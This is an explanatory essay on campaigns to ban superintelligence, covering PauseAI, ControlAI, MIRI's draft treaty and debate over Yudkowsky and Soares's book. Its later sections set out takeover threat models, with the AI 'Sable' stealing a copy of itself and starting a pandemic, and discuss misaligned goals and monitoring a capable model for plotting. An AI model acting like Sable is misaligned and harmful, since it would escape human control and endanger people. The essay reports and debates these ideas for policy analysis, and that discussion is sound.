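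These are good experiments, but they measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Lazar and his co-authors were more concerned with what societies choose to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

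Governments noticed the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. But the statement did not put extinction on Downing Street's agenda, because discussions there had begun before 30 May, as Lazar and colleagues mentioned in their reply. Sunak's interest also does not show that his officials neglected anything else as a result.

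### From the sentence to a ban

Campaigners later used the sentence to argue for a much stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI, one of the groups that want a ban, quotes the sentence in full on its page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, and tells readers that a ban can prevent the risk. Its headline attributes to leading experts the view that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", but at least one signatory, Schneier, did not think AI posed any risk of extinction when he signed.

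ControlAI does not claim that the signatories want a ban, and it lists the campaign's own supporters separately. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that the head of OpenAI supports one. Some signatories endorsed a prohibition in 2025, and CAIS called for a slowdown in 2026, but most of the 2023 signatories have never asked for a ban.

The statement is fair evidence that many experts, and the companies' own leaders, considered the danger real. To justify a ban, a campaigner must also show that nobody is likely to learn to control superintelligence in time, that governments could enforce a ban across borders, and that milder measures would not be enough. Treating a risk as a priority does not necessarily lead to a ban, since most governments already treat nuclear war as a priority and the nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

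Krueger argues for the missing premises. He told the Canadian committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that so few companies can make advanced chips that governments could control the supply. In 2023 Hinton and Hassabis agreed with him about the danger but did not believe the world could be made to stop. CAIS had kept that disagreement out of the statement so that all of them could sign.

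On the day the statement was released, Lazar and colleagues had drawn an even more drastic conclusion than ControlAI's. They wrote that if the industry leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. Lazar and colleagues meant this as a reason to doubt that the signatories believed it. An executive could reply that the danger was further off, or that if one company closed, its rivals would carry on. Both replies are consistent with the statement, but the second is also an argument for rules that bind every company.

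## PauseAI, ControlAI and the dispute over how much to ask for

Well before the superintelligence statement of October 2025, two campaign groups were asking for rules that would bind every AI company. PauseAI set out to build a public movement for an international treaty. ControlAI wrote a plan for banning superintelligence and argued for it in a series of meetings with legislators. Many people who shared their fears thought they were asking for too much or campaigning too loudly.

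### PauseAI and its treaty

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 with an online chat server, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. The group wants governments to sign a treaty that halts the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems and sets up ways to verify compliance and a permanent body to enforce it. The halt would have no end date and would last until people know how to keep superintelligent systems safe and under control, which makes it closer to a conditional ban than to a pause.

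PauseAI does not ask any country to stop alone. This is a reasonable answer to critics of the pause letter, who had objected that rivals would carry on. But it means that nobody has to stop until the United States and China agree. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and the campaign in America is run by PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders. PauseAI's organisers reply that other governments can push the two powers towards a treaty and propose terms that neither would accept from the other.

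The group's leaders describe the treaty as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one appeared. They think a movement needs a single clear demand, because people will not rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. Dan Hendrycks had left policies out of the extinction statement for much the same reason. PauseAI now opens its home page with FLI's superintelligence statement.

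By mid-2026 PauseAI was active in more than 15 countries and had thousands of supporters and volunteers, on a total budget of less than $600,000 since 2023. Its leaders put ControlAI's budget at about ten times their own and warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October. Its protests were still growing. About 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI ran with other groups in February 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the crowd at a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000.

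Perhaps the group's most concrete result followed a much smaller request. Its British chapter wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis about Google DeepMind's safety commitments, and 60 policymakers signed it. Press coverage of the letter established that the company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to test it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though Google could have been planning this anyway.

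### A plan for twenty years

ControlAI is a nonprofit founded and directed by Andrea Miotti. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a three-phase plan intended to deal with the risk of extinction "for at least 20 years". The plan covers a much longer period than the six-month pause FLI had asked for, because Miotti and the two co-authors thought the problem would take a generation.

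*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique that began at a research contest co-hosted by ControlAI, describes the prohibitions in Phase 0, called Safety. Countries would restrict work on superintelligence and on AI systems that could escape containment or improve themselves. Developers would need licences, based largely on the computing power used in training. They could deploy a system only after making a valid safety case, a documented argument that it is safe. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut systems down.

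Independent national regulators would enforce these rules. They could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence, fire a team, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. In a later policy brief, ControlAI suggested giving this job to the AI safety institutes that some governments already had.

The critique describes Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium. Miotti and colleagues wrote that the measures, if governments carried them out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. That reads more like an estimate of how long the measures would work than an expiry date.

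A national ban would fail if another state or a rogue group went ahead, so Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between governments. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and to engineer AI that is safe by design. The plan would delay very powerful AI for a long time, but it ends with such AI under human control.

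One reader who discussed *A Narrow Path* online objected to its rule against AI systems improving other AI systems, because it seemed either too unpopular to pass or, if softened, too weak to matter. The reply was that the rule covered only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code, and so left most software alone. But ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system fit that description, so the few programs affected would include the ones on which AI companies spend the most money.

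*Local Detours* examines how Phase 0 would work in China and raises doubts mostly about enforcement. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they could not be independent of politics. Local officials who wanted growth might help a favoured laboratory mislead inspectors. During a clean-air campaign in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A company could also train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them. China's leaders might abandon the treaty once the country could make its own advanced chips.

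These are informed guesses about a treaty nobody has signed, but the pollution case is a real precedent. The critique recommends inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out in China's civil nuclear industry. It also concludes that the United States and the leading AI laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

### Briefing legislators one by one

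ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a two-step method. Campaigners write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and try to get each to take a position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research, and licensing.

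ControlAI's staff began in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, writing to lawmakers who had never heard of them. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one policy adviser had briefed over 70 by mid-May 2025. These lawmakers came in roughly equal shares from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

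The fullest figures are in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which the forum user lgonza wrote with a colleague from a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. By 5 May 2026, the British team of about three full-time people had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed the campaign's statement. Almost half of the politicians who were briefed and were not already supporters went on to sign. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

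The group has used the same method abroad. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It had one staff member in Canada, where its work led to the parliamentary hearings at which David Krueger testified.

The statement the British lawmakers signed is much milder than *A Narrow Path*. It cites the warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it does not mention a ban. ControlAI's public campaign page does call for prohibition. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary listed there as a supporter, writes that "control must come first", which is not a call for a ban either.

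lgonza and the co-author compared this campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, won 87 MPs in about 12 months. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. Counting only MPs, it had fewer than 50 after 16 months, so the People's Pledge was much faster. It also started with rich and well-connected backers and a cause that most voters already supported. ControlAI had neither.

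Signatures also do not guarantee legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Two months later the Commons had not yet considered it. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI.

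By September the demand matched the plan. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that, a week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. If these were largely the same people who had signed the milder statement, most of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were willing to go further when asked.

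Miotti (2026) repeated the demand in *TIME* on 23 September. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The aim was the same as in 2024, but by 2026 there were bills for governments to support.

### Working quietly or stating the full demand

For years most people who worried about advanced AI avoided this kind of campaign. They took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks, and asked for what they thought they could get. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, credits this "inside game" with President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers inside the companies also won more computing power for safety work.

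These are larger achievements than either campaign group can show, but rules that a few officials support can disappear when those officials leave, and not all of these have lasted. President Trump rescinded the executive order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

PauseAI's leaders argue that a movement is needed to give politicians public support. By their account, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more of that support. A politician in her position takes a political risk by opposing a growing industry and gains nothing unless voters care. MIRI, which had turned from technical research to arguing publicly for a halt, also decided to say openly what it wanted.

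Campaigners often cite California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 to argue that supporters of a bill gain nothing by keeping it modest, because companies will fight it anyway. The bill applied only to very large or expensive models, and required safety plans, outside audits, whistleblower protections and a way to shut a model down. Several leading AI companies still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The argument is only half convincing, because the bill did pass the legislature, which is much further than any ban on superintelligence has got.

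Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy quoted by Transformer, thinks a mass movement would do damage. He expects slogans to dominate it and "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals, while serious organisations suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, fears that people who understand the subject poorly would outnumber the rest. He mentions data centres' water use, where the two camps can hardly agree on the facts.

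PauseAI shows some sign of this. A founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The branch responds by keeping its message to politicians focused on extinction. Someone who attended the London march in February was disappointed that PauseAI's own speaker did not mention extinction.

A related worry is that campaigners will lose control of the political pressure they create. AI companies could set up a body to regulate themselves, get it written into a treaty, and use it to stop their competitors while exempting their own "safety research". Railway companies are said to have used an American regulator for their own purposes in a similar way. PauseAI's leaders take this worry seriously, but answer that a precise demand is harder to distort than a vague one. They add that headquarters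 can stop any chapter that goes astray from using PauseAI's name, though this would do little against a company's lobbyists.

ControlAI's experience suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different things: how bluntly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. Its staff talk to lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words" in private meetings, but until 2026 they mostly asked British lawmakers to sign something moderate. About half of those they briefed signed, which is fairly good evidence that politicians will tolerate frank talk of extinction. It is much weaker evidence of how they would have reacted to a demand for a ban in the first meeting.

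Some proposals fall between modest regulation and a ban. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, by the Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory, describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI once their safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Development would continue until experts called a halt, whereas ControlAI's plan would forbid superintelligence until experts knew how to control it, a difference that matters most when the experts are unsure.

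### Whether a radical demand helps the moderate one

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and it can help or hurt the movement's moderates. A legislator who has just heard a demand to ban superintelligence may find a licensing law reasonable. The call for a ban has widened the Overton window, so licensing is now nearer the middle. But opponents may also present licensing as the first step towards a ban and hold moderates responsible for the radicals' demands. Mowshowitz, for example, complained that opponents used the pause letter as a club.

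Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that a radical group can draw attention to an issue so that "all boats rise", but that violence can bring down the whole movement. Her example of the good effect is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself declared that they had failed. In its research, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits them with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate organisations made progress and policy changed.

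It is hard to know how much of this Insulate Britain caused, since we can't know what would have happened without the blockades. More importantly, Insulate Britain used radical methods to demand home insulation, which hardly anyone considers an extreme idea, while PauseAI pursues an extreme demand through lawful marches and letters. The insulation case suggests that disruptive protest can attract attention to a cause, but it does not show that asking for a ban makes licensing look moderate.

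An experiment could test whether a radical demand on AI helps moderates. Researchers would show some people a call to ban superintelligence and others a call for licensing or an unrelated text, then ask everyone what they thought of the same licensing law. If the first group liked the law more than the others did, the result would support the campaigners' claim. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a similar design but did not vary the demand. ControlAI's meetings cannot settle the question either, because the group did not randomly assign lawmakers to hear different requests. For now, the claim is plausible but rests on analogy.

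### Polarisation and extreme protest

Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in America and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, so long as they accept its solutions, and tries to appeal to both parties. PauseAI likewise chooses language and allies that it hopes will appeal across the political mainstream.

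They may not be able to control this, because other groups have started making similar demands. On 20 October 2026 American activists held a walkout to "freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that they wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE. Most of these belong to the American left, and neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is on the list. According to Mills, Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street in London on 5 December, where they also demanded a halt to data centre expansion.

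Some campaigners may think a larger crowd is worth the risk, but a Republican who sees that list of partners could easily conclude that freezing AI is a Democratic cause. Political spending also encourages a partisan split. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not. Britain looks less divided so far. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne both supported Sobel's emergency amendment.

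The other fear is violence. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and its leaders have promised to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. A peaceful group probably can't do more, but newspaper readers may confuse organisations with such similar names and aims.

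Hunger strikes are harder to classify. In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought putting pressure on a company meant coming back every day and "actually being annoying". His fast was lawful and harmed nobody else, but it was more confrontational than anything PauseAI had organised. PauseAI wants to look mainstream, which some of the people most frightened by AI will find too tame.

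## The case for a ban by Yudkowsky and Soares, from a 2023 essay to a 2025 book

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for more than any of these campaigners, and did so before most of them started. *TIME* published his essay on 29 March 2023, the day the press reported the pause letter, so the strongest demand of the period appeared at about the same time as the mildest request for a halt. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the letter's signers and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

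### The demand in the essay

FLI had warned about AI that could compete with humans, but Yudkowsky was more worried about what would happen once AI was smarter than people. In *TIME*, he wrote that people in other fields can learn from failure and try again, but that a failure with smarter-than-human AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Scientists and engineers rarely get anything right on "the first really critical try", and he did not think AI researchers were working in a way that would let them. He wrote that their field would have to close the next day if it were held to the standards for an ordinary road bridge.

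Yudkowsky meant the second half of the essay's title, *We Need to Shut it All Down*, literally. He wanted governments to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the halt with military strikes if necessary. He argued that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent them. He did not expect the halt to happen, and wrote that it would feel like a miracle. He asked for it anyway because he believed policymakers would agree to something so large only if they understood that their own children would otherwise die.

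Business Insider noted that Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for over 20 years, but probably few of his earlier warnings reached as many people. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* came up at a White House press briefing, which delighted one reader discussing a forum copy of the essay. Another was appalled that a prominent member of their community wanted governments to commit in advance to attacking other countries, even nuclear powers.

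The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the essay also cost the field money. In the discussion under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described meeting someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but who assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the *TIME* essay was a big part of the reason. This is a guess based on one conversation, but it resembles Mowshowitz's complaint about how opponents used the pause letter.

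### MIRI turns from research to persuasion

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, and at first he wanted to build a superintelligence, as Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, a review of his book for the magazine *Asterisk*. He soon decided that it would be dangerous. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, its staff tried from about 2006 to build a community of people who cared about such risks. They turned in 2013 to the mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent should reason, and in 2017 to more practical engineering research. All this was meant to help solve the alignment problem, or how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

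By 2022 Yudkowsky had more or less given up on that. On April Fools' Day he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the announcement only ostensibly a joke.

MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority in 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In a paper on its communications strategy, MIRI stated its objective as "Shut it Down" and said that nothing less would prevent a disaster. It remarked that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, which is a problem for a group that thinks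 getting half of what it asks for would achieve almost nothing. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams and had money for about two more years.

MIRI's pessimism about alignment deserves some weight because its researchers had worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone. But they took their own approach, and most researchers who entered the field later do not share their conclusion. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, describes MIRI as increasingly isolated in a field that Yudkowsky founded.

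### The argument of the book

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025. They do not think any existing AI system could kill everyone, and they do not predict when superintelligence will arrive. Their thesis is that if anybody builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. The argument goes roughly like this:

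1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. To make a chatbot, engineers run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves. Nobody can read those numbers and tell how the system will behave, much as parents cannot read a baby's character from its DNA.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. A chess program defends its queen as if it wanted to win, because training rewards whatever wins. A more general system will also come to act as if it wants things, but they may not be the things its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people invented ice cream.
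3. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to remove people, and it would succeed. It could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody expects.
4. There is no second try. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.
5. So nobody may build it, however careful or well-meaning they are, until people understand far more than they do now.

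The book has three parts. The first covers the opening steps of this argument, the second tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world, and the third explains why the problem is hard and what governments should do about it.

### Whether training produces alien goals

Hardly any informed critics deny that developers grow AI systems or that training can go wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, rejects their thesis and their recommendations. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), he still called the book's first two parts the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience.

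Collier's more awkward objection is that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly as it rewrote itself. If that is right, it hardly matters how developers make today's systems. Collier takes this as a sign that no evidence about real AI could change Yudkowsky's and Soares's minds. She may be right about them, but a conclusion can have two good reasons, so the earlier argument does not discredit the newer one.

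Collier also thinks the way AI systems are grown might make them less alien, because developers train them on human-written text. The book's example of strange behaviour is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 professed love for a journalist and expressed jealous rage. Jealousy is not very alien, and developers have since learned to prevent most such behaviour. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was hardly ever openly hostile. She concedes that the same methods may not work on much more capable systems, so the good behaviour of chatbots is only weak evidence about a superintelligence.

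Kraus criticises the comparison with evolution because AI companies supervise training, stop it to run tests and change the procedure when the results look odd, while no engineer did any of this with evolution. In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier, then list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and that nuclear weapons developed from earlier explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

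These analogies make it believable that a superintelligence would end up with goals nobody intended, but they are much too loose to make it nearly certain. Shlegeris adds that the case is stronger for a vastly superhuman system than for one that only just surpasses human intelligence, which somebody would presumably build first.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. In their story, the AI Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, and only later makes itself into a full superintelligence.

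Kraus thinks the story shows how many things have to go right for the AI. Sable might fail if its developers took warning signs more seriously, or if they or the laboratories guarded their files properly. Cheaper AI models could read everything a more capable one writes and look for signs of plotting. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and they could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Their answer depends on alignment being about as hard as they believe, so it does little to persuade a reader who doubts that.

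He also finds the world around Sable too passive. Its developers do almost no safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. At the start of the story Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, yet hundreds of companies adopt it without asking questions. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence suggest that people are already more aware of the danger than the characters in the book.

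Shlegeris has few objections to the story, but doubts that an AI that took over would necessarily kill everyone. This challenges the claim in the book's title but matters less for policy, since few voters would accept a permanent loss of control even if most people survived.

### Whether there is only one try

Reviewers disagree most about the claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier thinks it makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, researchers can study systems a little weaker than the dangerous one and learn from their failures. The book covers the idea of a sudden leap in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there.

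Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his argument does not need a sudden leap. Max Harms of MIRI defended this claim at more length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even if they have learned a lot from building many earlier spacecraft. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until humanity had lost.

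Harms adds that gradual progress can still be very fast. MacAskill, who is more optimistic than most people in this debate, expects AI to make three to five years' worth of progress in one year once it has fully automated AI research.

In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had made Yudkowsky and Soares's view sound too extreme. She still thought their scenario required a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

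Harms is right that, however fast progress is, there will be a first system capable of taking over, and a failure with that system would be final. But we can't infer from this how much practice researchers will get beforehand, or how much of it will carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on that practice to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Engineers have landed spacecraft on Mars after testing them only on Earth, though they have also lost several.

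Shlegeris disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares most about whether experience with powerful AI before superintelligence would help. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence today. But he argues that by the time anybody can build it, researchers may have worked with powerful AI for years and often seen it do harmful things they did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this experience would not save us, and Shlegeris complains that they say almost nothing about why.

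AI might also do some of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too capable to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Shlegeris thinks they have not answered the most thoughtful versions of the idea, but admits that hardly anyone has published those. One commenter on his review wrote that relying on it would mean going from alchemy to a first-time moon landing in about three years. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that some AI will be clever enough to help and safe enough to use, which seems fair, though that possibility is not much to rely on.

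### Why a ban and not safety standards

Governments usually regulate dangerous technology by setting standards. An aircraft maker must show that a new model is safe, and when one crashes, investigators find the cause and the rules improve. This requires a test that separates safe designs from unsafe ones, and enough survivors to learn from the failures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence allows neither, and a licensing office would have nothing to check applications against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team, says that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body".

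A reader who prefers regulation therefore has to reject the claim that there is no second try, at least in the sense that experience with weaker systems will not be enough. That reader can accept the rest of the argument and still want safety standards, as long as the standards can improve along with the technology. Shlegeris takes roughly this position and finds "relatively incremental interventions" much more promising than a halt.

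MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which governments and researchers do many things that each help a little. In his review, quoted under *A Reply to MacAskill*, he objects that a ban is extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments handled it badly. If only the leading companies stopped, others would catch up, and more companies would be racing when work resumed. He also fears that people who hear that only a worldwide ban can save them will conclude that nothing can.

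One commenter asked MacAskill how small measures would ever add up to a delay of several decades. They probably would not, but MacAskill does not think the world needs such a delay. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote the reply, had thought MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going, but after talking to Shlegeris he accepted that he had been overconfident about this. MacAskill wants governments to be able to monitor computing power and slow AI down later, which is close to the fallback that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for readers who are not ready for a ban.

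Supporters of a ban do not need to be certain of disaster. Harms argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the book makes a claim about what will happen, not about how confident readers should be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. MacAskill says he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks only a moratorium could reduce it.

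This seems to be a better argument than the one in the book, because many more experts would accept its starting point. But it requires its own premise, that no milder measure would reduce the risk enough. Whether that is true again depends on how much people can learn before the first superintelligence is built.

### What the book and the draft agreement would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing chatbots, and they would make exceptions for medical AI under proper supervision. Soares later supported FLI's superintelligence statement, which has none of this detail.

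Collier wrote that more mainstream safety organisations see such policies as impossible to carry out and likely to "tank the global economy". Harms found this strange, arguing that few private owners would notice the limit, since eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, and that giving up future growth is not the same as becoming poorer. He is probably right about ordinary users, but less so about investors, who have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

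MIRI's team worked out the details in a draft treaty, which the longer version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) prints in full with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto. The draft measures AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and sets these limits:

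- Nobody may train a new system with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing system further.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

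By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceed the draft's highest limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Under the draft, people could keep running these models but could not improve them much. For DeepSeek-V3, further training would be limited to about 3% of the computation used to train the original.

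The commentary estimates how long 16 H100s would need to reach the limits if they ran at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic. The table extends this estimate to other numbers of chips, assuming the same efficiency and a price of $30,000 per chip.

| H100 chips | Approximate price | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the book's limit) | $240,000 | 15 days | 4 years |
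| 16 (the draft's limit) | $480,000 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A university group with 16 chips could therefore train a small model every week without asking anyone. To break the main prohibition in secret, it would have to run the same chips for two years, and to match DeepSeek-V3 it would have to run them for six years.

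The plan is weaker against a government that wants to cheat. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 of these chips, but is unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the main prohibition in under two weeks. The team deliberately set the limit below the point where it expects danger, so this would not be a disaster in itself. But in a year, the site could perform about 30 times as many operations as the draft allows.

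### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need about three times fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a system that takes 10²⁴ today. Someone with 16 chips could then spend a week training, without permission, a system as capable as one whose training the draft now prohibits altogether.

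The team therefore wants to ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train one model across many small sites. The last matters because 100 separate groups of 16 chips, worth about $50 million, could reach the main limit in a week if they managed to work together. The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Inspectors would interview AI researchers and track their jobs, which the team thinks is feasible because only about 5,000 people do this work at the top companies. Research on particular uses of AI, such as finding new drugs, could continue.

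Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but their arithmetic shows that a limit on chips alone would not last. This is also a problem for milder proposals, including any licensing system based on computing power. Restrictions on research, however, would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips. The team concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might explore new approaches to AI unnoticed.

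### Force and the end of the ban

The draft keeps the threat of force from the *TIME* essay but adds more conditions. Members may sabotage a country's computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. They must normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, publish their reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate.

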